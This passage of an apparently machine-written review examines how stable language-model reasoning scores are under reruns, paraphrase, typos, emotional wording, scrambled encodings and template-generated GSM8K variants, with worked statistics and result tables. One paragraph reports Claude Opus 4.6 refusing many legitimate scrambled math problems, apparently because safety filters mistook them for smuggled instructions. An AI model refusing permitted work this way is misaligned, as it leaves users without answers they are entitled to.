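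Potamitis and colleagues then looked for ways to reduce the variation. Clearer prompts and better extraction of answers raised the average score but left the spread about the same. More reasoning effort increased the cost without reliably improving the score or its stability. Larger models did vary less than smaller ones from the same family, and search strategies varied less on the arithmetic puzzle when a perfect checker scored their intermediate steps.

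In a test of three strategies on three tasks, all with GPT-4.1 Nano, scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more. Two of the nine combinations were uninformative because every run had the same score. These strategies chain together many calls to the model, and some may include random steps of their own, so the result is weak evidence about a reasoning model that answers a question in a single call.

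In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found much less variation in a simpler setting. They gave three models 150 tasks that each required correctly formatted calls to software tools, and ran every task ten times at temperature zero. The models switched between right and wrong on only one, three and four tasks respectively. Short outputs may be part of the reason, since the one model with its thinking mode on averaged just 189 thinking tokens.

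### One percent or a quarter of the variance

ReasonBENCH also splits the variance in scores by source, and the results seem contradictory. Repeat effects account for only 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models, yet the factors in the analysis leave 24.8% and 26.7% unexplained, respectively. Potamitis and colleagues take the small repeat effects to mean that rerun noise does not drive the variance.

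That conclusion depends on a narrow meaning of "repeat". The analysis starts from scores on individual questions and accounts for differences between tasks, systems and questions, including that some questions are harder for particular systems. The repeat term then measures whether whole runs score higher or lower overall. Given this setup, most of the remaining variation must come from the same system scoring differently on the same question in different runs, which is the variation that matters for a perturbation test.

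The two figures are compatible because changes on individual questions largely cancel out in a run's total score. If runs are independent and $v_i$ is the variance of the result on question $i$ between runs, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score of a run}) = \frac{1}{N} \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i.$$

Suppose a model always solves 40 of 100 questions, never solves another 20, and has an even chance on the other 40. Between any two runs, about 20 answers will switch between right and wrong, but the standard deviation of the score across runs is only about 3 points. Differences between runs account for 42% of the variance in individual answers, while the variance of the overall score equals 0.4% of that same total.

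The same calculation roughly fits ReasonBENCH, whose tasks have 50 to 109 questions each. If a quarter of the variance comes from independent changes on individual questions, changes in a whole run's score should account for about 0.25% to 0.5% of it. The reported figures are somewhat higher, so scores on questions in the same run may rise and fall together slightly.

A stable overall score is therefore poor evidence of stable answers. A handful of total scores also gives a less precise estimate of run-to-run variation than the individual answers do. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual answers.

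### Requiring several correct answers

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, propose G-Pass@k to measure stability on individual questions. It is the chance that at least a set share $\tau$ of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A researcher generates $n$ answers to each question, of which $c$ are correct, and calculates

$$\text{G-Pass@}k_\tau = \mathrm{E}_{\text{questions}}\left[\sum_{j=\lceil \tau k \rceil}^{k} \frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

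The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers drawn at random from the $n$ include exactly $j$ correct ones. The sum starts at the smallest $j$ that meets the required share. Liu and colleagues recommend generating at least $3k$ answers.

For example, take one question with nine answers, six of them correct, and $k=3$. There are 84 ways to choose three answers.

- All three are correct in 20 of the 84 selections, so the score at $\tau=1$ is 24%.
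- Exactly two are correct in another 45. At $\tau=0.5$, which requires at least two correct answers, the score is 65/84, or 77%.
- Only one selection has no correct answer, so the chance of at least one is 99%. This is the older measure pass@k, which G-Pass@k approaches as $\tau$ nears zero.

At $\tau=1$, G-Pass@k works like the consistency rate, with reruns in place of variants, and the same compounding applies. On a set of competition and exam problems, the early reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 81.1% with greedy decoding and 69.5% when all 16 answers to a problem had to be right. If R1 had an 81.1% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get all 16 answers right only 3.5% of the time. It must therefore have solved most of these problems almost every time, with its failures concentrated in the rest.

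High accuracy from memorization may be less stable. Liu and colleagues deliberately contaminated a small model's training data, and its greedy accuracy rose. But the gap between greedy accuracy and the share of questions the model answered correctly 16 times widened from 5 percentage points to between 18 and 26. Some widening is expected because a model that solves few questions has less room for a gap.

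*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) makes a similar comparison on 100 short questions designed to trigger a tempting wrong answer. One is whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock to get a boat repaired. Consistency here means the share of questions a model answers correctly in every run.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% | 6.3 |
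| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69.0% | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% | 12.7 |

Haiku 4.5 is more accurate than GPT-5.4 but less consistent, though with 100 questions the 5-point difference in consistency could easily be chance. Tang says the consistency figures come from 10 runs per question, but the results include only 300 answers per model, which means three runs. The accuracies by category also fit three runs, because each category has five questions and every accuracy is a multiple of one fifteenth. Ten runs would probably have produced larger gaps because of compounding. Another language model graded the answers, so some of the inconsistency may come from the grading.

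### What one run per variant can show

For a single question, the effect of chance on a perturbation test can be worked out exactly. Suppose a model has probability $p$ of solving the original and $q$ of solving the variant. With one run of each, the chance of getting exactly one right is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \underbrace{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{wording}}.$$

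The chance part is the disagreement expected from reruns with no change in wording. It is the average of how often two runs of the original disagree and how often two runs of the variant disagree. If $p$ is 80% and $q$ is 60%, the original and variant disagree 44% of the time. Reruns of the same version disagree 40% of the time on average, so only 4 points come from the change in wording.

With one run per version, the expected rate of changed answers is an upper bound on the effect of the wording, and so is the expected brittleness share. To separate wording from chance, a researcher can run each version at least twice and subtract the average disagreement between reruns of the same version. The accuracy drop doesn't have this bias. In the example, its expected value is 20 points with any number of runs, and extra runs only make the estimate more precise.

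The comparison must use the same unit on both sides. Chen and colleagues also reworded their prompts, and report that rewording produced 11 to 58 times as much spread as rerunning. But their rerun figure measures the spread of whole-test scores, while their rewording figure measures the spread of results on individual tasks. As the ReasonBENCH figures show, the first is bound to be much smaller. Their appendix also gives the rerun spread for individual tasks, which makes a fairer comparison possible. Squaring each standard deviation gives approximately the share of paired results that differ:

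| Model | Differ between reruns | Differ between wordings (median pair) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1–0.3% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0–1.2% | 1.0% |

Rewording still matters for the first two models, but for the 70B model it changed no more results than rerunning did.

Reruns are a less useful control when the model's output is completely repeatable. They show no variation, so any change in the answer after an edit is due to the edit, but the model may have been so close to a tie that almost any edit would have changed its answer. The better control is then another edit that shouldn't matter. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer on 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

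## Rewording, typos and scrambled text

For the strongest models, a clean paraphrase usually lowers accuracy less than misspelled or broken-up words do. Romanou and colleagues compared the two on the same questions, drawn from six multiple-choice benchmarks that include MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They altered the text in 15 ways and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models, which anyone can download. Opus 4.5's accuracy fell by only 0.38 points under the worst of three kinds of paraphrase, compared with 6.49 points under the worst of six kinds of damage to words.

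The table gives the accuracy drop for some of these changes, averaged over the six benchmarks. Negative numbers are gains.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the originals | 78.64% | 73.97% | 81.53% | 43.48% |
| Paraphrase with new sentence structure | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.49 | −1.78 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
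| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 9.32 |
| Common words such as "the" deleted | 4.56 | 8.34 | 5.05 | 6.15 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 | 1.47 | 9.42 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 | 4.64 | 21.61 |

At the default settings, the software put typos into about half the words, though it left equations alone. It also inserted up to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten, often in the middle of a word. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt was a much smaller change, but it halved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 21.9%. That is no better than guessing among four options, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

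Differences of about a point mean little here, because each version ran only once and padding the prompt with spaces raised Opus 4.5's score by 1.46 points. The model's 0.38-point loss from paraphrasing is effectively zero.

GPT-5's results are harder to interpret because it ran with minimal reasoning, so they are weak evidence of how the model performs at full strength. It also lost at least 3.5 points from every change except padding. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.68 points, while no other model lost more than 1.1. Losses this similar suggest a common cause, perhaps a difference between the baseline run and the others, more than sensitivity to each change. It is also unclear how much the other models reasoned. In the main text they output an answer letter, but the prompt in the appendix allows free reasoning first.

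The brittleness share was about half for most of the open-weight models and a little over a quarter for the two commercial ones. These figures are upper bounds, and harsher changes would raise them.

Llama 3.1 8B did better on all three kinds of paraphrase than on the original questions. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language. The result may therefore not extend to the ways people rephrase things. In contrast, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports significantly lower scores for 34 older models after GPT-4o mini reworded six benchmarks, but those models had to pick an answer immediately, without reasoning.

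### Theorems in other words

Thomas and Thomas looked for changes on individual questions rather than in averages. They took 103 theorems from Mathlib, a library of mathematics in which a computer has checked every proof. GPT-4o reworded each theorem in up to eight ways, and nine models judged whether each statement was true or false.

Some rewordings only swapped in synonyms, changed notation or rephrased "for every". Others made active sentences passive, or replaced "if and only if" with "exactly when". Some reversed comparisons, so √x ≥ 0 became 0 ≤ √x, and some replaced terms with their definitions, so "prime" became "has exactly two positive divisors". The last kind restated the theorem in a different mathematical style.

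The table shows results for a first set of 50 theorems. The last column gives the conditional inconsistency rate (CIR), which counts only systematic failures over eight sampled answers, except where marked.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency rate | CIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 82% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 82% | 8.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.4% | 80% | 10.0% (single answers) |
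| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 80% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.3% | 78% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0% | 78% | 18.4% (single answers) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 74% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 66% | not reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 50% | 35.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 got 86% of the statements right, but it got every version right for only half the theorems. That is still more than the 33% or so expected if errors were independent at the same accuracy, with about seven versions per theorem, so Haiku's errors cluster in certain theorems.

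CIR gives a fairer comparison. On the 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in the original wording, it ranged from 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 to 41.9% for Haiku. DeepSeek V3 misjudged at least one rewording of two of these theorems, and Haiku did so for 18. The contrast was similar on the larger set's 84 shared theorems, at 9.5% against 41.7%.

In the repeated samples, Haiku got at least one reworded version wrong for 37.5% of the theorems it knew, and nearly all of those failures were systematic rather than random. Haiku is the only clear outlier, and the other models' error margins overlap too much to rank most of them.

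Every theorem in the original set is true, however, so a model that answered "true" to everything would score 100% on both accuracy and consistency. To check for this, Thomas and Thomas wrote a false counterpart to each of the 50 theorems, for example by dropping a condition, and reworded those too. Average accuracy across true and false statements was 93.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 89.3% for Haiku, compared with 50% for a model that always answers "true". Both models were more consistent on the false statements (86% and 82%) than on the true ones (74% and 50%). Rewording tends to make Haiku reject theorems it had accepted, and much less often makes it accept false statements.

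This control supports Haiku's low score better than DeepSeek V3's high score. Only the two Claude models were tested on the subtle false statements, while an eight-model pilot used obvious negations. A model with a slight bias towards answering "true" could still look more stable than it is.

Most of the models also had only 20 tokens for their answer, too few to work anything out in writing, so the test measures their snap judgements about mathematics. These models had different weaknesses. Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the reversed comparisons and GPT-4o failed none, but GPT-4o did slightly worse on unpacked definitions. These contrasts are rough because the smallest groups of rewordings have only about 25 statements each. Some of GPT-4o's rewordings were also wrong, a problem covered in the later discussion of checking variants.

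### Emotional wording

People often write to a model when they are annoyed or worried, but benchmark questions are almost always neutral. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) trained small language models to rewrite problems in six emotional tones while keeping every number and relationship. They used 900 problems, 700 of them arithmetic and 200 from the science benchmark ARC, and tested 18 models on the 5,400 rewrites. When several rewrites passed their checks, they chose the one furthest from the original wording, so the test favours heavily reworded problems.

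In one GSM8K problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours, at 18 mph, and the question is how far he is from his house. The answer is 3 × 18 = 54 miles. Qwen 2.5 3B solved the original, a neutral rewrite and a wordier paraphrase. On a version reworded to express disgust, with "nauseating" trips at a "pathetic" speed, it answered 234, the total distance driven.

On GSM8K, the average accuracy of the twelve smaller or open models fell from 78.6% to 73.5%. The average for a second group, which includes GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.4, fell from 96.5% to 94.2%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 97.0% to 95.8%. Across all models and benchmarks, disgust lowered accuracy the most (6.4 points on average), followed by fear (5.2), and joy lowered it the least (1.9).

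Several controls suggest that the emotional content is the cause. Neither plain paraphrases of similar length nor rewrites in archaic or bureaucratic style made a systematic difference. Gross physical detail lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, even without any emotion words. Dokme and colleagues conclude that vivid content competes with the mathematics for the model's attention, and that an unusual style alone is harmless.

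They also had a model that had never seen the originals rewrite the emotional versions in neutral prose. Models then correctly answered 70% of the problems they had missed only in the emotional versions. Some of those would probably have been answered correctly after any rewording, so average accuracy is a better guide. Neutral wording raised the smaller and open models' GSM8K accuracy to 77.4%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. The stronger group recovered only about a third, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 95.8%.

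If removing the emotion doesn't restore the score, emotion may not have lowered it. A few rewrites that changed the problem and slipped past the checks would also lower the score, and at 97% accuracy a handful is enough to explain the loss. Dokme and colleagues place GPT-5.4's loss near the noise floor. On the science questions, however, neutral wording raised the stronger group's accuracy from 94.2% to 95.9%, recovering most of the drop from the original 96.3%, so a small emotional effect probably remains for some of these models.

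### Typing errors

A misspelling can reduce accuracy more than rewording a whole sentence because it changes the tokens that the model reads. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelled 10% of the words, either by replacing one character with a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent characters. In a third version, they left the words unchanged and added fillers such as "um". On GSM8K, the open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on the clean text, 84.0% with fillers, 70.6% with wrong keys and 56.9% with swaps.

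Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to misspelled words breaking into unfamiliar tokens, which then draw more than their share of the model's attention, the weighting that determines how much each token influences the others. They tested this by intervening inside four open models. Giving a model the attention pattern from the clean text while leaving the misspelled tokens in place lowered accuracy further in three of the four. Correcting both the tokens and the attention recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three models, but not in Qwen3.5-9B.

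Llama 3.3 70B scored 95% on the clean text of GSM8K, 91% to 93% with errors of the kind that text-scanning software makes, and 79% with swaps. The scanning errors lowered accuracy less than swaps did even though they broke words into more fragments, so the number of fragments is not what matters most. Zhu and colleagues think the scanning errors produce more familiar fragments.

A simpler explanation for part of the damage is that some swaps alter numbers. If a swap turns the 48 in the problem about Natalia's clips into 84, she sells clips to 84 friends in April and 42 in May. This variant is not answer-preserving, because the correct total is now 126 while the answer key still lists 72. Nothing in the text shows that the number has changed, so no reader could recover the original. Among GSM8K problems that the four open models had solved in clean form, swaps that hit a numeral led to a wrong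 answer 77% of the time, compared with 33% for swaps that didn't.

This matters for the most surprising result in the paper, which concerns GPT-5.4. Zhu and colleagues ran the same model with reasoning switched off and with reasoning set to high, on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks:

| | Clean | Wrong keys | Swapped characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, reasoning off | 97% | 93% | 82% |
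| GSM8K, high reasoning | 96% | 87% | 73% |
| Average of four benchmarks, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| Average of four benchmarks, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

The fall from 96% to 73% is far too large to be chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long reasoning trace carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it. But the evidence that reasoning makes the problem worse is weaker than the evidence that typos reduce accuracy, because with 100 questions the difference between 82% and 73% is only about one and a half standard errors.

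Altered numbers could also produce this pattern. If each numeral has a 10% chance of being altered, a problem with three numerals has a 27% chance of containing at least one altered numeral. The risk from swaps is lower, since they cannot change a single digit. A model that reasons carefully from the printed text then solves the altered problem correctly but is marked wrong, because the answer key is for the original problem. A model that has memorized the published problem might even score higher.

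Numbers can't explain every drop in accuracy, though. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, and wrong-key typos in the text cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 86% to 63% with high reasoning, but only from 83% to 77% with reasoning off. Typing errors therefore do seem to harm this model, and HellaSwag gives stronger evidence than GSM8K that reasoning makes the harm worse.

Correcting the text before the model answers can recover some of the lost accuracy, but it can also lower accuracy further. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, spell-checking recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama 3.1 8B lost to wrong-key typos. It slightly lowered accuracy on text with swapped letters because the checker sometimes chose a different real word. When the model repaired the prompt itself, its BoolQ accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote the passages that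 the questions depended on.

Some failures have more to do with output than with reasoning. Romanou and colleagues also tested Qwen3 32B on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and word-level damage cut its score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models had copied the broken words into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs no longer ran. On GSM8K, the same model fell from 65.1% to 20.5% when padding surrounded the prompt. But the GSM8K baselines are suspiciously low. Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8% on clean GSM8K in this set-up but over 90% in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, so the scoring may have failed to count many correct answers, and padding may have changed how often this happened.

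### Raising the severity

Golsefid's study turned 100 GSM8K problems into 4,473 tests by applying seven families of changes at five levels of severity, then ran four models on them. The typing errors it introduced left the numbers intact, and the stronger models handled them almost perfectly. The table gives accuracy on the originals and magnitude-weighted stability (accuracy with more weight on heavily altered text) for the six families that preserve the answer.

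| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrase | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Typing errors | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Formatting | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Extra background text | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

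No model reached a collapse point under paraphrase or formatting changes, even at the highest level. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did not collapse under typing errors, irrelevant sentences or background text. The weaker models collapsed under different changes. Phi-4-mini, a small open model, collapsed at level 2 of the typing errors but was unaffected by either kind of added text. GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 1 of the irrelevant sentences and level 3 of the background text, although it does better than Phi-4-mini on the originals.

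All four models' accuracy collapsed when conflicting instructions were added after an unchanged problem. It is debatable whether obeying such an instruction shows bad reasoning, since the model may have understood the problem but followed the wrong instruction.

Averaged across all seven families, accuracy falls from 0.98 on the originals to 0.65 at level 5 for o4-mini, from 0.94 to 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.89 to 0.41 for GPT-4o mini. Most of the drop comes at the last step, which looks like a breaking point for heavily altered text.

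The overall curve should not count as evidence of sensitivity to wording, because it mostly reflects the seventh family, the unanswerable questions. The five levels in this family are different kinds of question, not increasing amounts of change. Level 1 leaves out necessary information, and the models flagged this 92% to 95% of the time. Level 5 rests on an impossible premise, which the three commercial models flagged only 7% to 8% of the time. Otherwise they tended to carry on with the arithmetic. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at solving the original questions, flagged 47%. Missing an impossible premise is a real failing, but it has nothing to do with sensitivity to wording.

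### Scrambled competition problems

The most extreme surface changes turn the question into a puzzle that the model must decode before it can start. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* applies 13 reversible encodings to problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a demanding American high-school mathematics competition. They fall into four groups:

- **Substitutions** insert double negations, replace words with defined opposites, or wrap terms in meaningless labels.
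- **Reversals** flip the order of the sentences, the order of the words, or the letters within each word. "Find the least prime" becomes "dniF eht tsael emirp".
- **Mixtures** interleave two problems by line, word or letter, and ask for the answer to only one.
- **Grids** lay the text out in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or in rows or columns that alternate in direction.

The prompt includes the rule and an instruction to recover the problem before solving it, except with the double negations, which need no decoding.

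Averaged over the 13 encodings, accuracy dropped by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the open models, it dropped by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Every model handled the substitutions fairly well, and the losses came mainly from encodings that scatter the letters. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked along the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked down the columns. Qwen3-30B scored 16% with the row layout and about 1% with the column layout.

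Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy dropped by an average of 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The paper hypothesizes that safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to smuggle in forbidden instructions. A refusal is still a failure for a user with a legitimate question, but it provides no evidence about how well Opus 4.6 reasons, so the 52% figure doesn't belong in a ranking with the other models' results.

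There is a decent case that these encodings test reasoning. Applying a stated rule to several hundred characters without error is a multi-step procedure, and a long calculation requires the same kind of care. The encodings lose no information, and a short Python script can undo each of them. According to the paper, they are trivial for a person with pen and paper, but it gives no results from people. Copying out a few hundred letters from a zigzag grid would surely produce some human errors too.

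But a wrong final answer doesn't show which stage failed. If a model decodes the text correctly with probability $d$ and solves a correctly decoded problem with probability $s$, and always fails otherwise, its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = d \times s.$$

If Gemini solves 99% of the problems it reads correctly, its 65% accuracy on the column grid means that it decoded about two-thirds of the problems, and its mathematical ability could be unchanged. Reading letters down a column is also unusually awkward for a model that receives text in tokens, so part of the difficulty is again perception. The benchmark scores only the final answer, and scoring the decoded text separately would distinguish decoding errors from mathematical ones. Decoding also fills the context with extra text before the mathematics begins, an effect that the paper studies separately by putting several problems in one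 prompt.

The 32,000-token limit also complicates the results, because the benchmark counts any output that reached it as wrong. On the rectangle encoding, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right, so many of its attempts probably hit the limit. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of them, or it might have kept writing without making progress. The limit explains less of Qwen3-30B's failure on the column grid. Its outputs there averaged 13,000 tokens, so no more than about 40% of them can have reached 32,000, and most of its failures ended before the limit.

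### Which changes still matter

Reasoning lets a model restate a garbled question before answering, but so far the benefit seems modest. When Romanou and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 questions with typos, deleted words or extra spaces, accuracy fell by 2.38 points if the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and by 2.79 if it did not. Both drops are smaller than those in the first table, at least partly because this analysis pools the questions from all benchmarks and leaves out answers that the software couldn't read. In tests by Dokme and colleagues, emotional wording lowered the smaller and open models' accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 5.1 points without a step-by-step prompt and 4.2 points with one.

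Reasoning shows its clearest benefit on difficult material. Thomas and Thomas tested nine models, including two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1. These two were the most stable on a separate set of 100 harder theorems, although they had not stood out on the easier ones. GPT-5.4, however, lost more accuracy to typos with reasoning on than with it off. Reasoning may help most when the text is intact and the problem needs working out, and it can't restore a number that a typo has replaced.

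Among the stronger models, rewording and formatting changes now have little effect on average scores, apart from the odd results for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning. Damaged words are a more serious concern. Opus 4.5 lost about 4 points with typos in half the words, and GPT-5.4 lost more than that with typos in a tenth of them, though on different benchmarks. Smaller and older models are less predictable, because a change that doesn't affect one can halve another's score. Paraphrases are still worth testing, most clearly because Haiku 4.5 can judge a theorem correctly and then reliably reject the same theorem when it is reworded.

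## New names and numbers from templates

Problems with new numbers have new answers, so a model can't solve them by remembering the published ones. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates that generate such problems in bulk. They concluded that language models probably imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than genuinely reason. The paper drew wide attention, but later work has weakened much of its statistical case.

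### How a template works

In one GSM8K problem, Sophie's nephew has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings his toys to 62, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − 48 = 14. Mirzadeh and colleagues converted it as follows:

1. They replaced the name, the word "nephew" and the four numbers with blanks.
2. They gave each blank a list or a range. The child can be a nephew, cousin or brother. The first three numbers lie between 5 and 100, the total between 100 and 500, and the answer between 85 and 200.
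3. They added a condition, which here is that the three numbers and the answer must add up to the total. Other templates require a division to come out whole.
4. They rewrote the solution with the same blanks, so that a program can calculate the new answer.
5. The program then drew random values and kept the sets that met the condition.

In one of the resulting problems, Valeria's nephew has 238 toys: 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and a tube of balls, so the tube held 90 balls. Software checked that each template still gave the original answer when filled with the original values. People read ten problems from each template and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models solved. A later benchmark, MGSM-Pro, applies the same idea in several languages.

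### What GSM-Symbolic found in 2024

Each template produced 50 new problems, giving 50 complete tests of 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues ran 25 models on these tests, with eight worked examples in the prompt. They reported that 22 models scored higher on the original questions than on the average new test. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, fell from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Scores also varied between the 50 tests, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

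Other versions changed the difficulty by removing or adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An easier version removes the price cut, and the call costs $36. A harder version adds another price cut after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off bills over $10, which brings it to $18.

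The last version, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The Gemma model is the instruction-tuned version, which has extra training to follow requests.

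| Model | Originals | One clause removed | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 92.5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
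| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 85.9 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

The widely quoted drop of "up to 65%" is the fall in Phi-3-mini's accuracy when irrelevant clauses were added to the problems. The drop is in percentage points, from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0% with the added clauses. Worked examples barely helped most models, even when all eight were solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause.

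Mirzadeh and colleagues base their conclusion partly on a definition of logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. A solver that reasons this way should not be affected by new numbers or by irrelevant details such as the size of a kiwi. They also note that accuracy fell faster as they added clauses, although the number of steps should grow steadily. Gemma 2 9B lost 14% of its accuracy with the first added clause and 39% of the remainder with the second. If each clause added one equally hard step, the proportional losses would be about the same.

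But a clause can add more than one step, as Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. The discount in the phone problem, for example, requires comparing the bill with $10 and then calculating a percentage. Even in 2024, the pattern did not hold for every model, since o1-preview did about as well with two added clauses as with none.

### How much of the drop could be chance

A score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 percentage points, as in the earlier examples:

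$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03.$$

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 84% to 96%. Many of the reported drops are smaller than 6 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the drops in accuracy with a one-sample t-test, comparing the average of the 50 new scores with the score on the original problems, which the test treats as a fixed number. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, object that the original score is also an estimate. They used Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance variation in both scores, and found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, while one did significantly better.

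Whether Gemma 2 9B's 7.9-point drop is statistically significant depends on the test. Its 50 new scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, so their average has a standard error of 0.4, and the drop is almost 19 times that. Treating the originals as an independent sample of 100 questions makes the same drop about 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance.

The second calculation is probably too cautious. The originals and the new problems share the same 100 templates, so a test with hard problems is hard in both forms. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that scores varied less between the 50 tests than their method predicts, and they suspect the shared templates are the reason. Another way to judge the drop is to treat the originals as one more test from the same templates. Gemma 2 9B's score of 87% is then 2.6 standard deviations above the average, which is unusual but could still happen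 by chance.

Ivanova and colleagues also pooled the results, using seven models from different families to avoid counting related models twice. They found some evidence of a general drop, with one-sided p-values of 0.023 for the largest models in each family and 0.039 for the smallest. They reject Mirzadeh and colleagues' view that the growing spread in scores on harder versions is a sign of pattern-matching. A score's standard error is largest near 50%, so it rises from 3 points at 90% accuracy to 4.9 at 60%, however the model solves the problems. The drop in accuracy when irrelevant clauses were added, however, was significant for all 25 models.

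In an appendix to the published version, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a solver who understands a problem should get it right every time, not 90% of the time, and that changing the names should not affect whether a solver gets a problem right or wrong. They compare this to a student who takes a test with ten grade-school and ten high-school questions. If the student can do only the grade-school ones, the score will be 10 every time. Gemma 2 9B's score varied when only the names changed.

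This is the argument from equivalent questions again. It supports the claim that the models were not ideal reasoners, but not the claim that accuracy is lower on new problems than on published ones, because the second claim is about averages.

### Giving each question its own baseline

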